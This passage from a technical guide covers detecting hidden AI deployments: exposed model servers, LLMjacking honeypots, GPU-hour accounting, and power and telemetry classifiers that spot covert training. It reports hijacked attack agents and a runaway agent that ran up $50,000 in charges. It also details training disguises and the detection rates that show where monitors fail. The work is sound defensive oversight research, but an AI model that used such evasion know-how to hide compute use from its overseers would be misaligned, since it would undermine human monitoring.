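The count is a total for the whole period, and far fewer servers were visible at once. SentinelLABS and Censys made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, which is the most hosts they could have seen on an average day. They saw 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. An operator that scans its network once a month would probably find the servers that stay up and miss many of those that run only briefly.

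About 32% of the hosts, or roughly 56,000, were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS couldn't tell how many of those servers their owners had approved, and some people may have opened theirs deliberately. It also couldn't identify the network type of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on how it classified them. An operator scanning its own addresses has a much easier job, because it can look up which account holds each one.

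SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software. SentinelLABS considers open servers with tools the most serious risk in the survey. Advertising tool calling doesn't prove that anyone had connected tools to the model, so an operator that finds such a server should check what the server can reach before deciding how urgent the problem is.

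### How attackers use open servers

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, October 2026) describes an attack tool that seeks out open model servers. The security company Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that records what intruders send to it, disguised as an unprotected AI service. The tool's operators took it for a real model, whose owner would have paid for the computing, and sent it their agent's full instructions. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

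The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The requests weren't all from this agent, and most were attempts to find out what models the decoy had, use stolen access keys or find exposed configuration files. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so it showed what the attackers wanted to do but not how often they succeed. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec didn't give a number of attackers or victims.

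Zenity, which also runs honeypots, caught three separate operators between March and May 2026 using its decoy servers to run hacking tools. Some intruders just want free computing. *LLMjacking* (2026) describes a honeypot that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and posed as a powerful AI server. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found it within three hours, and the honeypot received 113,000 requests in a month. Visitors used it for jobs such as processing technical documents and writing erotic novels, and didn't try to take over the machine.

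This kind of misuse is hard to detect through discovery because the intruder doesn't need to start a machine, install a program or copy any weights. If someone accidentally opened the company's registered staff assistant to the internet, the approved model would still be running on the approved GPUs, so the resource list, disk scan and process list would match the register. The server's request log would show the misuse as calls from unfamiliar addresses or requests unlike those staff normally make. The request that Symantec captured included about 74 tool definitions, which would be very unusual in a staff chat assistant's log.

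Attackers also look for AI gateways, which forward requests to a company's paid accounts with model providers. An attacker can misuse a gateway without using the company's GPUs, so the only sign may be a larger bill for tokens.

Help Net Security notes that most AI tools share one common interface, so a single scanner can find model servers, gateways and test systems. Operators can use such a scanner too, but they need to run it often. If they scan once a week, a server that someone opens at a random time stays open for an average of three and a half days before the next scan, compared with the three hours Shodan took in the Raspberry Pi experiment. A daily scan cuts the average to 12 hours. An alert on the administrative log when someone makes a machine public would be faster still, though it won't help if the machine was already public and someone only changed the model server's setting.

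### Estimating how many deployments nobody found

An operator can use the overlap between the results of two searches to estimate how many deployments both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a disk search finds 80 deployments, a process inspection finds 60, and 48 appear in both. Together they have found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different deployments. The process inspection found 48 of the 80 that the disk search had found, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all deployments, then its 60 are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

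estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

So both searches missed about eight deployments. Chance alone could easily shift the estimated total by eight in either direction, so it is only a rough figure.

The analyst also has to match the two lists correctly. The disk search may identify a deployment by the name of its virtual machine, and the process inspection by the name of a container. If she misses eight of the 48 matches, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 120. Both searches should also cover the same period, because a deployment that ended before the second search began cannot appear on both lists.

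The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a deployment found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the other. In practice, the same things tend to make a deployment easy or hard to find in both. Suppose there are really 100 deployments, half on standard machines and half on machines that engineers built by hand. Each search finds 80% of the first half and 20% of the second:

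| | Standard machines | Hand-built machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deployments | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the disk search | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by the process inspection | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the searches found 66 deployments, so the operator would conclude that the searches had missed about eight, when they had missed 34. The easy-to-find deployments appear on both lists, and the large overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

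Models that neither search can find are a worse problem, because they don't affect the calculation at all. In the first example, the company might have recently bought a smaller firm whose cloud account neither search covers. If 30 models are running in that account, the true total is 130. The searches still find 80 and 60 models, with 48 in common, so the estimate remains 100.

The estimate is more useful if the two searches rely on different evidence. A disk scan and a resource query may both use the same list of connected accounts and so miss the same forgotten one. Finance records might include that account, and a network scan might find a model server in it if the operator knows its addresses. But if one search mostly finds managed services and the other mostly finds models on virtual machines, their small overlap can inflate the estimate. For example, if they find 80 and 60 deployments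 with only ten in common, the formula gives 480. The operator would do better to estimate the two kinds of deployment separately, using two searches for each that can both find that kind.

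## Accounting for every GPU-hour

A disk search or network scan has to recognise a model to find it. GPU accounting doesn't, because the operator only needs to know that a GPU was busy and whether anybody had asked for it. This takes three records of the same hours:

- The scheduler's allocations show who requested each job, which GPUs it got, and when it started and ended.
- The GPUs' own readings show how busy each one was, how much memory and power it used, and which processes were using it.
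- The bill shows how long each rented machine ran. For machines that the operator owns, a power meter on each server does a similar job.

Suppose the company that runs Heron has a cluster of machines with eight GPUs each, so each machine offers 192 GPU-hours a day. The table shows how five of them might look after a day.

| Machine | GPU-hours allocated | GPU-hours busy | Bill or power meter | Likely explanation |
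|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 192 | 165 | High power | An ordinary job that sometimes waits for data |
| 18 | 192 | 4 | Low power | A job that has hung, or a team holding GPUs it doesn't need |
| 19 | 0 | 190 | High power | Work that bypassed the scheduler |
| 20 | 0 | No readings | High power | Broken monitoring, or someone has switched it off |
| Outside the cluster | 0 | No readings | 24 hours billed | A machine that someone rented directly |

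The bill is essential in the last case, which intruders have already caused. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts an incident from a September 2026 report by Google's threat researchers. An intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account with an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder then requested a higher quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs, started several large machines and kept them running at the company's expense. A cluster scheduler would have had no record of those machines, and they probably didn't have the company's monitoring software either. The quota request should have appeared in the administrative log before the first GPU-hour.

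### Attaching GPU readings to a job

NVIDIA's monitoring software is called Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM. NVIDIA explains how to connect it to Slurm, a widely used scheduler:

1. Before a job starts, Slurm runs a short script called a prolog, which tells DCGM to start recording under the job's ID.
2. The job runs without any changes to its own code, and DCGM collects readings from the GPUs.
3. When the job ends, Slurm runs another script, the epilog, which stops the recording and saves a report.

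NVIDIA's example report covers a job that ran for 49 minutes on eight GPUs, so it occupied 6.5 GPU-hours. It ran eight processes and used about 4.1 million joules, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours. One of the GPUs averaged 59% utilisation. If the others were similar, the job kept its GPUs busy for about 3.9 of those GPU-hours.

The work on machine 19 doesn't appear in these reports because no job started there, so no prolog ran and DCGM had no job to report on. The operator also needs to collect readings continuously from every GPU, whether or not it is allocated to a job, and match them to the scheduler's allocations. Somebody usually has to build that link. Maret, in *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job?*, asked other Slurm users for examples because Slurm didn't seem to expose the information by default.

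AMD's monitoring tool for its own GPUs can link GPU activity to scheduled jobs. When a job starts, the scheduler's scripts write a file for each GPU with the job's ID and user, and the tool attaches both to every reading from that GPU. An operator can then set an alert for any GPU that is active but has no job attached.

"Active" needs a careful definition. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* describes SM activity, a measure that covers the GPU's main processing units and is sampled by DCGM once a second by default. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the units worked the whole time, or that all of them worked for a fifth of the time. Work waiting for data from memory also counts as active. An operator might count a GPU as active in any minute when its SM activity averages more than 5%.

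An idle model server would fall below that threshold, but its weights would still occupy GPU memory, so the operator should also investigate any unallocated GPU with more than, say, 1 GB of memory in use.

### Why the records disagree

Most mismatches have innocent causes, and some of those causes are larger than the jobs the operator is looking for.

Clock differences are a common cause of mismatches. The scheduler and the GPU machines record times separately, so if a machine's clock is 30 seconds slow, its GPUs will seem to start work 30 seconds before the scheduler allocated them. On a cluster that runs 1,500 eight-GPU jobs a day, the same error on every job could make 100 GPU-hours a day appear to fall outside the allocated times. DCGM's recordings can also cause mismatches, because they start and stop with the scripts and can include idle time before and after the real work. Operators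 can synchronise the clocks and ignore mismatches that last less than about five minutes, as long as they add up repeated short ones.

Health checks can also use GPU time that no user requested. DCGM's more thorough tests take over a GPU and run real computations on it, and NVIDIA says the long version takes about 15 minutes. Running it on every GPU in a 1,024-GPU cluster in one day would use 256 GPU-hours. It is better to submit the tests through the scheduler under a registered maintenance account, so that they have an allocation like any other job.

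A crashed job can leave a process running after the scheduler has marked the job as finished. The GPU then looks like one with a hidden workload. The process's login and start time will usually identify the job it came from, and the epilog can stop leftover processes before the scheduler gives the GPU to someone else. If the machine fails, the epilog may never run. In a system like AMD's, the old job's file might then stay in place, and the next program on that GPU would appear under the old job's name.

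GPU numbering can also cause errors. Princeton University documents a machine on which GPU 0 in the software's numbering is device 2 in the operating system's. A script that uses the two numbers interchangeably could credit a job to the wrong GPU, which would then appear idle despite having a job, while the GPU actually running the job would appear busy without one. Matching the records by each GPU's unique hardware ID is safer.

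Shared GPUs are harder to account for. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into up to seven parts, and DCGM can report on the whole GPU or on each part. If the operator collects only the total, a hidden program in one part is hard to distinguish from legitimate work in the others. Some schedulers avoid this problem by limiting what they measure. According to IBM's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) features*, the LSF scheduler provides DCGM usage data for jobs in "exclusive process" mode, which lets only one process use a GPU at a time. DCGM's report on a process also counts "conflicting processes". In this mode, any number above zero is worth investigating as a possible sign of a hijacked server.

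Finally, some readings are missing. DCGM publishes blank values when an engineer pauses it to use another NVIDIA tool, and it can return zeros if the operator requests too many measurements too often. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* warns that selecting a measurement doesn't guarantee that a given system will produce it. An operator who treats blanks as idle time could overlook a lot of work. If 3% of the readings from 1,024 GPUs are blank, they cover 737 GPU-hours a day, nearly four times what a hidden job on eight GPUs would use. A separate power meter can help fill these gaps and expose forged readings.

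### Looking for 8 GPUs among 1,024

A cluster of 1,024 GPUs has 128 of these eight-GPU machines and offers 1,024 × 24 = 24,576 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the scheduler allocates 22,000 of them, and the GPUs are busy for 17,600, because jobs spend some of their time loading data or waiting for a person. Someone then starts a hidden job that keeps eight GPUs busy all day:

hidden use = 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 192 GPU-hours

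Busy time rises to 17,792 GPU-hours, which is still 4,208 less than the scheduler allocated. Subtracting one total from the other therefore reveals nothing. The operator has to estimate from past data how busy the allocated GPUs should have been, and look at the difference:

unexplained use = measured busy GPU-hours − expected busy GPU-hours

Suppose this difference averages zero on normal days, with a standard deviation of 100 GPU-hours. The hidden job adds nearly two standard deviations, which is noticeable but could easily be chance. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an alarm at 200 GPU-hours would go off falsely about eight times a year and catch the hidden job on 47% of days. Raising the threshold to 300 would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but the alarm would then catch the job on 14% of days. A job would have to use about 20 GPUs for the higher threshold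 to catch it on 95% of days.

Averaging over a week makes the hidden job easier to detect. The standard deviation of the daily average falls to about 38 GPU-hours, so the job's 192 GPU-hours a day stand out clearly, but by then it has used 1,344 GPU-hours. The calculation also assumes that errors on different days are independent, which is doubtful when a slow clock causes the same error every day. It fails if the operator's baseline already included the hidden job.

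Checking each machine separately avoids most of these problems. If the scheduler hasn't assigned machine 19 to anyone, its expected use is zero, and the ordinary variation on the other 127 machines doesn't matter. With a five-minute tolerance, an alert could go out in the sixth minute, when the job has used less than one GPU-hour. The operator already has the data and only needs to compare them machine by machine before adding them up.

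Unregistered work is also easier to spot in the power use of a single server than in that of a whole building. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers with H100 GPUs peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, below their rated 10.2. At that rate, 128 servers would peak at about 1,075 kilowatts, and each would account for less than 1% of the total. Training language models also causes large power swings, as *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes, so one extra server would be easy to miss on the building's meter. If each server had its own meter, a supposedly idle one drawing several kilowatts would be obvious.

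### What a job that small could run

Eight GPUs are enough to run a very large model. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes experiments on a single node with a 235-billion-weight model, the same size as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. The table shows how many NVIDIA H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, are needed to hold a model's weights. Compressed copies typically use 4 or 8 bits per weight.

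| Number of weights | At 4 bits each | At 8 bits each | At 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion (Heron) | 15 GB, 1 GPU | 30 GB, 1 GPU | 60 GB, 1 GPU |
| 235 billion | 118 GB, 1 GPU | 235 GB, 2 GPUs | 470 GB, 4 GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB, 4 GPUs | 1,000 GB, 8 GPUs | 2,000 GB, 15 GPUs |

These are minimums, because a server also needs memory for the requests it is answering, and a busy service needs more GPUs to answer quickly. Even so, every model in the table fits on fewer than 20 GPUs, the smallest number that the cluster-wide alarm could reliably catch in a day. That alarm is useful for large training runs, but an operator worried about a hidden copy of a model has to check individual machines. For a model of Heron's size, the check should cover individual GPUs and, where the operator has divided a GPU, each part of it.

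A power alarm also needs a lower threshold for inference than for training. The power-control study found that GPUs stay below their maximum power when generating text with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Work inside an approved allocation

If someone runs a second program on the eight GPUs approved for the staff assistant, the operator won't detect it by comparing allocations with readings. The operator has to estimate how much computing the approved work should have needed.

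A budget for each job is the simplest approach, and it works best when set close to the job's normal use. The test-repair agent, A-087, is allowed 40 GPU-hours a week. Suppose its test jobs usually take 20 minutes on two GPUs, or two-thirds of a GPU-hour. A four-hour job on the same GPUs would use eight GPU-hours, which is well within the weekly budget but twelve times the usual amount. A limit on each job would catch it on the first day.

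The staff assistant is meant to run all week, so a time limit won't help. Instead, the operator can compare its GPU use with the number of tokens it handled. Suppose tests show that the server handles 2 million tokens per busy GPU-hour, and that yesterday the model proxy logged 180 million:

expected use = 180 million / 2 million = 90 GPU-hours

If the GPUs were busy for 150 hours, the requests don't account for 60 of them. The operator should take the token count from the proxy, because an intruder who controls the model server could alter the server's own log.

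Throughput varies, though, because a server that handles many requests together processes more tokens per GPU-hour than one that handles them one at a time, and long prompts take more work than short ones. If the rate normally varies by 20% in either direction, 180 million tokens could take anywhere from 75 to 113 GPU-hours. An extra 60 GPU-hours would still look suspicious, but an extra 15 would be within the normal range.

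Operators can also compare a training job's speed with its normal speed. If a 64-GPU run normally completes 1,000 training steps an hour and somebody diverts eight of its GPUs to other work, it might slow to about 875. A failing GPU or slow storage could have the same effect, so the operator would first ask the job's owner about the slowdown. If it remains unexplained, patterns in power draw and memory traffic may help show what kind of work the GPUs were doing.

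### Spending on models that run elsewhere

An agent that calls outside models can spend a lot of money while every GPU in the company's own cluster is idle, so the company also has to monitor its spending.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a September 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent belonged to a financial-services company and was trying to repair a corrupted ledger entry. Churchill writes for a vendor and is retelling Mandiant's account, but in both versions no attacker was involved, and the agent may well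 have had a valid register entry.

The calls cost about $3.30 each, and the agent was spending more than $800 a minute. If billing data arrived six hours late, an agent running at this rate would have spent $300,000 before the first charge appeared. A daily budget alert based on the same data would be just as late. Counting calls as they pass through a model proxy is much faster. If the agent normally made ten calls a minute and the proxy stopped it at 50, the loop would have ended within the first minute.

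Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one group used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to restrict them. An alert might have gone unread in that time, so an automatic rate limit seems essential here.

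A thief who takes a company's key can bypass the limits on its proxy by calling the provider directly. The company can detect this by comparing the proxy's log with the provider's usage records, just as it compares allocations with GPU readings. If the proxy logged 9 million tokens and the provider charged for 31 million, 22 million bypassed the proxy. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders also had to switch on AI services that the victim wasn't using. The administrative log would record that change before any large charges began.

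Spending limits work best when they are narrow. The security company Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. A company that normally spends $100,000 a month and sets a single alert at 120% of that amount could lose almost $20,000 without triggering it. For a key that normally costs $200 a month, the same threshold would trigger an alert after an extra $40.

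Forcepoint also simulated an agent that read a web source designed to keep suggesting new topics. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that the agent made 500 calls, the most the simulation allowed, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow new topics and an automatic stop, it made one call, costing $0.02. The prices were invented for the demonstration, so the useful result is the drop in calls.

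Costs can build up slowly over a session without any single request looking excessive, so the company needs a limit on the total cost of each session as well as on individual requests. SC Media cites an OWASP estimate that one turn of a conversation can cost about $0.001 at the start and $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the model has to process a growing history each time.

Automatically stopping a customer-facing service when it reaches its limit on an unusually busy day may cost more than the extra tokens. A company might stop agents and experiments automatically, but give customer-facing services a higher limit and warn the person on call earlier.

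Setting any of these limits requires some idea of normal use, which many companies don't have yet. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. He considers this an ideal time for intruders to slip into company accounts and servers, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use. Until a company has a few months of its own data, it could base each limit on what the owner expects to spend and review it weekly.

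## Telling training from other work by power and GPU readings

An operator can learn from GPU accounting that 60 busy GPU-hours are unexplained, but not what the GPUs were doing. Power draw and other GPU readings can often narrow down the kind of work. Researchers have mainly used these readings to tell training from inference, which would expose a tenant or employee who registers a model server and then trains a model on it.

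### Earlier work on hidden cryptocurrency mining

Security researchers were working on a similar problem, detecting secret cryptocurrency mining, before hidden AI training became a concern. Miners earn money by repeating one kind of calculation as fast as possible. On ordinary computers the electricity usually costs more than they earn, so some secretly use other people's machines.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tried to detect cryptocurrency mining using counters built into a computer's main processor. They recorded 28 kinds of event, such as failed lookups in the processor's fast memory, while two laptops mined 11 cryptocurrencies or did 11 other demanding tasks, such as encoding video. Their best classifier was right at least 99.9% of the time, and five seconds of data were enough. But half of the samples were mining, which is far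 more than an operator would normally see, and a signature learned on one model of processor did not work on another.

Zou, Ge and colleagues studied shared GPU machines for scientific work in *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (2020). Security on those machines mostly protects the login, which doesn't stop an authorised user from running a miner. The team compared 83 authorised programs with 17 unauthorised ones, including miners and password crackers, and told them apart with over 95% accuracy on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They had to work around missing data because NVIDIA's standard monitoring command lost about 30% of the samples.

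Later detectors, such as the one in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024), also measure how much a GPU's workload varies from moment to moment. Relying on a single reading is risky. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a program standing in for a miner drew a steady 87 watts on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, about twice the idle level, but the utilisation reading stayed at 0%, so an alert based only on utilisation would have missed it.

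### Why training leaves a different trace

The difference comes from the backward pass and the weight update, which inference doesn't need.

A forward pass takes about two calculations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because at each layer the GPU has to work out how the error depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's input. For Heron, the invented model with 30 billion weights, this gives:

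forward pass = 2 × 30 billion = 60 billion calculations per token

backward pass = 4 × 30 billion = 120 billion calculations per token

Training therefore takes about 180 billion calculations per token, three times as many as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that this limits how well anyone can disguise training. Someone training a model can move the energy use around, but can't avoid it without training less.

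A busy GPU may draw about the same power for either job and get through fewer tokens when training, so training doesn't necessarily draw three times as much power. Unless the operator has a reliable token count to compare with the energy used, it has to look at how the readings change over time.

The weight update helps distinguish training from other work. It involves little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the GPU's power draw briefly falls. When many GPUs train a model together, they also pause their calculations to exchange results. According to Kimpson and colleagues, power in a large training run rises and falls about once a second. A model server has no such steady rhythm, because the group of requests it is working on changes at every step as requests arrive and finish.

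Some inference resembles training. A server first processes many of the prompt's tokens at once, much like the forward pass in training. It then generates the reply one token at a time, which depends more on the speed of the GPU's memory. A server that summarises long documents spends much of its time processing prompts, so it can look more like a training job than a chat assistant does.

Rahman and Tajdari ran models in 286 configurations on an H100 GPU without training them. In 101 of these (35%), the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was within the range for training. A simple cut-off would misclassify many of these jobs as training, so they built a classifier that also uses patterns over time.

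### Classifying jobs from GPU telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second through NVIDIA's standard monitoring interface: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the rest of the machine. None of these readings contains a tenant's code, data or weights, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job.

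They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and mining. The classifier works as follows:

1. It divides each recording into overlapping 30-second windows.
2. It calculates 166 figures for each window, such as the average power, the growth in memory use and the strength of any regular cycle.
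3. It gives these figures to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether the window shows training.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of training (its recall) and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Five-second windows worked almost as well, so the time needed to collect data isn't the main constraint.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware if its training data was varied enough. When trained on eight of the GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on datacenter GPUs was often below 50%. An operator would therefore want training examples from several kinds of datacenter GPU. *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes a related problem with fault detectors trained to recognize normal readings, which need a separate baseline for each system. These baselines are hard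 to provide in a cloud with many different machines.

Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised as something else, using 20 families of disguise. A classifier that had seen only ordinary work missed some of these disguises completely, but once it had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it. An operator can't expect to have examples of every disguise, so the results on unseen ones are more informative. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out one family at a time:

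| Disguises left out of the classifier's examples | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average of 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The two families designed with access to the classifier's internals | 43% and 87% |
| The four families that spread training over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |

(Gargiulo and Kulp later gave the average for all 20 families as 98.2%, but that figure is the classifier's overall accuracy.)

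Detection rates varied a lot around the averages. Five of the 20 families had rates below 90%, and one of the earliest and simplest was caught only 59% of the time. The high rates for tests on several GPUs are encouraging because large training runs need many, but no test used more than eight.

Metering the whole computer's power as well as the GPU's might help detect some disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer used about 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU reported. During some disguised runs, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because the disguise made the CPU work hard, which the GPU's own readings didn't show.

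The headline accuracy warrants caution because the data didn't include serving many users at once, which is probably the most common approved AI job in many datacenters. The accuracy also depends on readings that haven't been falsified, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to record how they are used.

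### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power cable of one H200 and made five-second recordings at about ten million samples a second.

The dataset contains 930 ordinary recordings. They cover 17 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads. Each model has ten recordings for inference and ten for each of three kinds of training, and each non-AI workload has ten. Another 680 recordings cover four disguises, with ten recordings per model for each disguise.

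The classifier first separates recordings of AI work from other recordings, and then separates training from inference. It uses the pattern of the current, including how much of the signal is at each frequency, and ignores the current's overall size. Reducing the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples a second lowered its accuracy only from 97% to about 95%, so an operator might manage with cheaper equipment.

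The table gives the results for the disguises. The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the speed losses come from four of those models.

| Disguise | Detected with no examples of disguises | Detected with examples of the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
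| D, with an extra check for weight updates | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The extra check looks for the brief fall in current during a weight update, which can disappear in figures calculated over all five seconds. It measures the depth of the deepest dip:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median current)

Disguise D typically produced dips with a depth of about 0.68, meaning the current fell to roughly a third of its usual level. The check counts a dip as a possible update if its depth is above a threshold of 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the classifier version. Because an idle GPU also draws less current, the check also requires more than half of the signal during the dip to be below 10,000 cycles a second.

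Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold just high enough that the check added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. It did add some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold.

Disguising a training run also slows it down. A run that would normally take ten days would take about 14 with a 28% loss of speed and about 33 with a 69% loss. The GPUs stay busy throughout, so the operator has more time to find the run through accounting or a disk search.

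The classifier has had one independent test on new recordings, with mixed results. Kimpson rebuilt it with slightly fewer measurements and a lower sampling rate, and reached 90.8% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data. He then tested two versions on recordings of his own small model. The version with examples of disguises caught all three hidden training runs but also labelled every window of approved prompt reading as training. The other version, without those examples, wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

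Differences in equipment and settings may partly explain why Kimpson did not match the original accuracy. Still, an operator who trains a classifier to recognize disguises should check that it hasn't also started to flag legitimate work, especially prompt reading, which seems the most important kind to test.

### How many alerts would be real

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but hidden training is presumably rare. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 jobs that tenants have correctly registered as inference or other non-training work. Another 10 jobs have the same kind of entry but are secretly training models. If the provider classifies each job once, with the rates that Rahman and Tajdari reported, it can expect:

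true alerts = 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10

false alerts = 10,000 × 3.06% = 306

Only ten of the 316 alerts, about 3%, are real. At half an hour each, an analyst would need 158 hours, or about four working weeks, to investigate them all. Approved training jobs don't add alerts, because the classifier's answer matches their entries.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, the classifier was right about 97.4% of the windows or runs it labelled as training. The classifier is the same here, but one job in a thousand is training, compared with more than half of their data.

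The published rates also seem to apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. Rahman and Tajdari write of predicting held-out runs, but in a footnote they describe the sample as 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. The three published rates support this reading, because together they imply that about 54% of the cases were training, whereas training made up 62% of the runs.

The difference matters because even a short job produces many windows. A one-hour job has 120 windows that don't overlap. If the provider raised an alert whenever any one of them looked like training, and errors in different windows were independent, the chance of a false alert for an innocent job would be:

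1 − 0.9694^120 ≈ 98%

The provider would then get about 9,800 false alerts. It could instead check three windows from each job and raise an alert only if all three look like training. If errors are independent, the chance that all three windows look like training for a job that isn't training is 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. The provider would expect less than one false alert from the 10,000 jobs and would still catch about 97% of the hidden training.

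Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If a server spends all day reading long documents, and this looks like training at ten o'clock, it will probably look like training at eleven. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 innocent jobs always look like training, and each of the others has a 1.08% chance of a random error in any window. The overall false-positive rate is still 3.06%, but repeated checks help much less:

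| Windows that must all look like training | False alerts if all errors are independent | False alerts if 200 jobs always look like training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 306 |
| 2 | 9 | 201 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 200 |

Further checks would leave the same 200 false alerts. In Kimpson's test, for example, one classifier flagged every window of prompt reading, so testing the same job again would have given the same wrong answer.

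Training can also stay hidden when a monitor repeats the same error. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training from a building's power meter in up to 73% of five-minute windows. If detection in each of a day's 288 windows were independent, the monitor should have caught practically every run within a day. It caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, so some runs were probably hard to detect all day. This disguise didn't slow the training down, but in small experiments the model needed 93% to 267% more computing to learn as much.

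Alarm rates per hour can be misleading for a similar reason. Kimpson's detector raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look unfamiliar. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU, a rate that would produce about 116 an hour on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The detector raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes of approved inference, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

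### Reducing the false alerts

The simplest change is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a window shows training, so an operator can raise the alert threshold without retraining the classifier. To have no more false alerts than real ones in the example, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% per job, about 30 times lower than the published rate. With a higher threshold, the classifier would also miss more hidden training.

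Showing that a classifier rarely raises false alerts takes a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that weren't training. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 537 independent non-training jobs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.56% at the usual 95% confidence limit, or 56 false alerts per 10,000 such jobs. A provider would need about 3,000 of these jobs without an error to show that the rate was below 0.1%, and they would have to resemble the jobs its tenants run.

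Another option is to classify fewer jobs. A provider mainly worried about large training runs could check only jobs that use at least 64 GPUs. With 200 innocent jobs of that size, it would expect about six false alerts at the published rate. However, a tenant could stay below the 64-GPU threshold by splitting a run between providers.

Separate evidence can remove persistent errors that repeated readings can't. A company could compare its own model servers' GPU use with the proxy's token count. If a flagged server appears to be training because it reads long prompts, the proxy's log should show enough prompt tokens to explain the GPU use. If this comparison cleared 90% of the innocent jobs, the 306 false alerts would fall to about 31.

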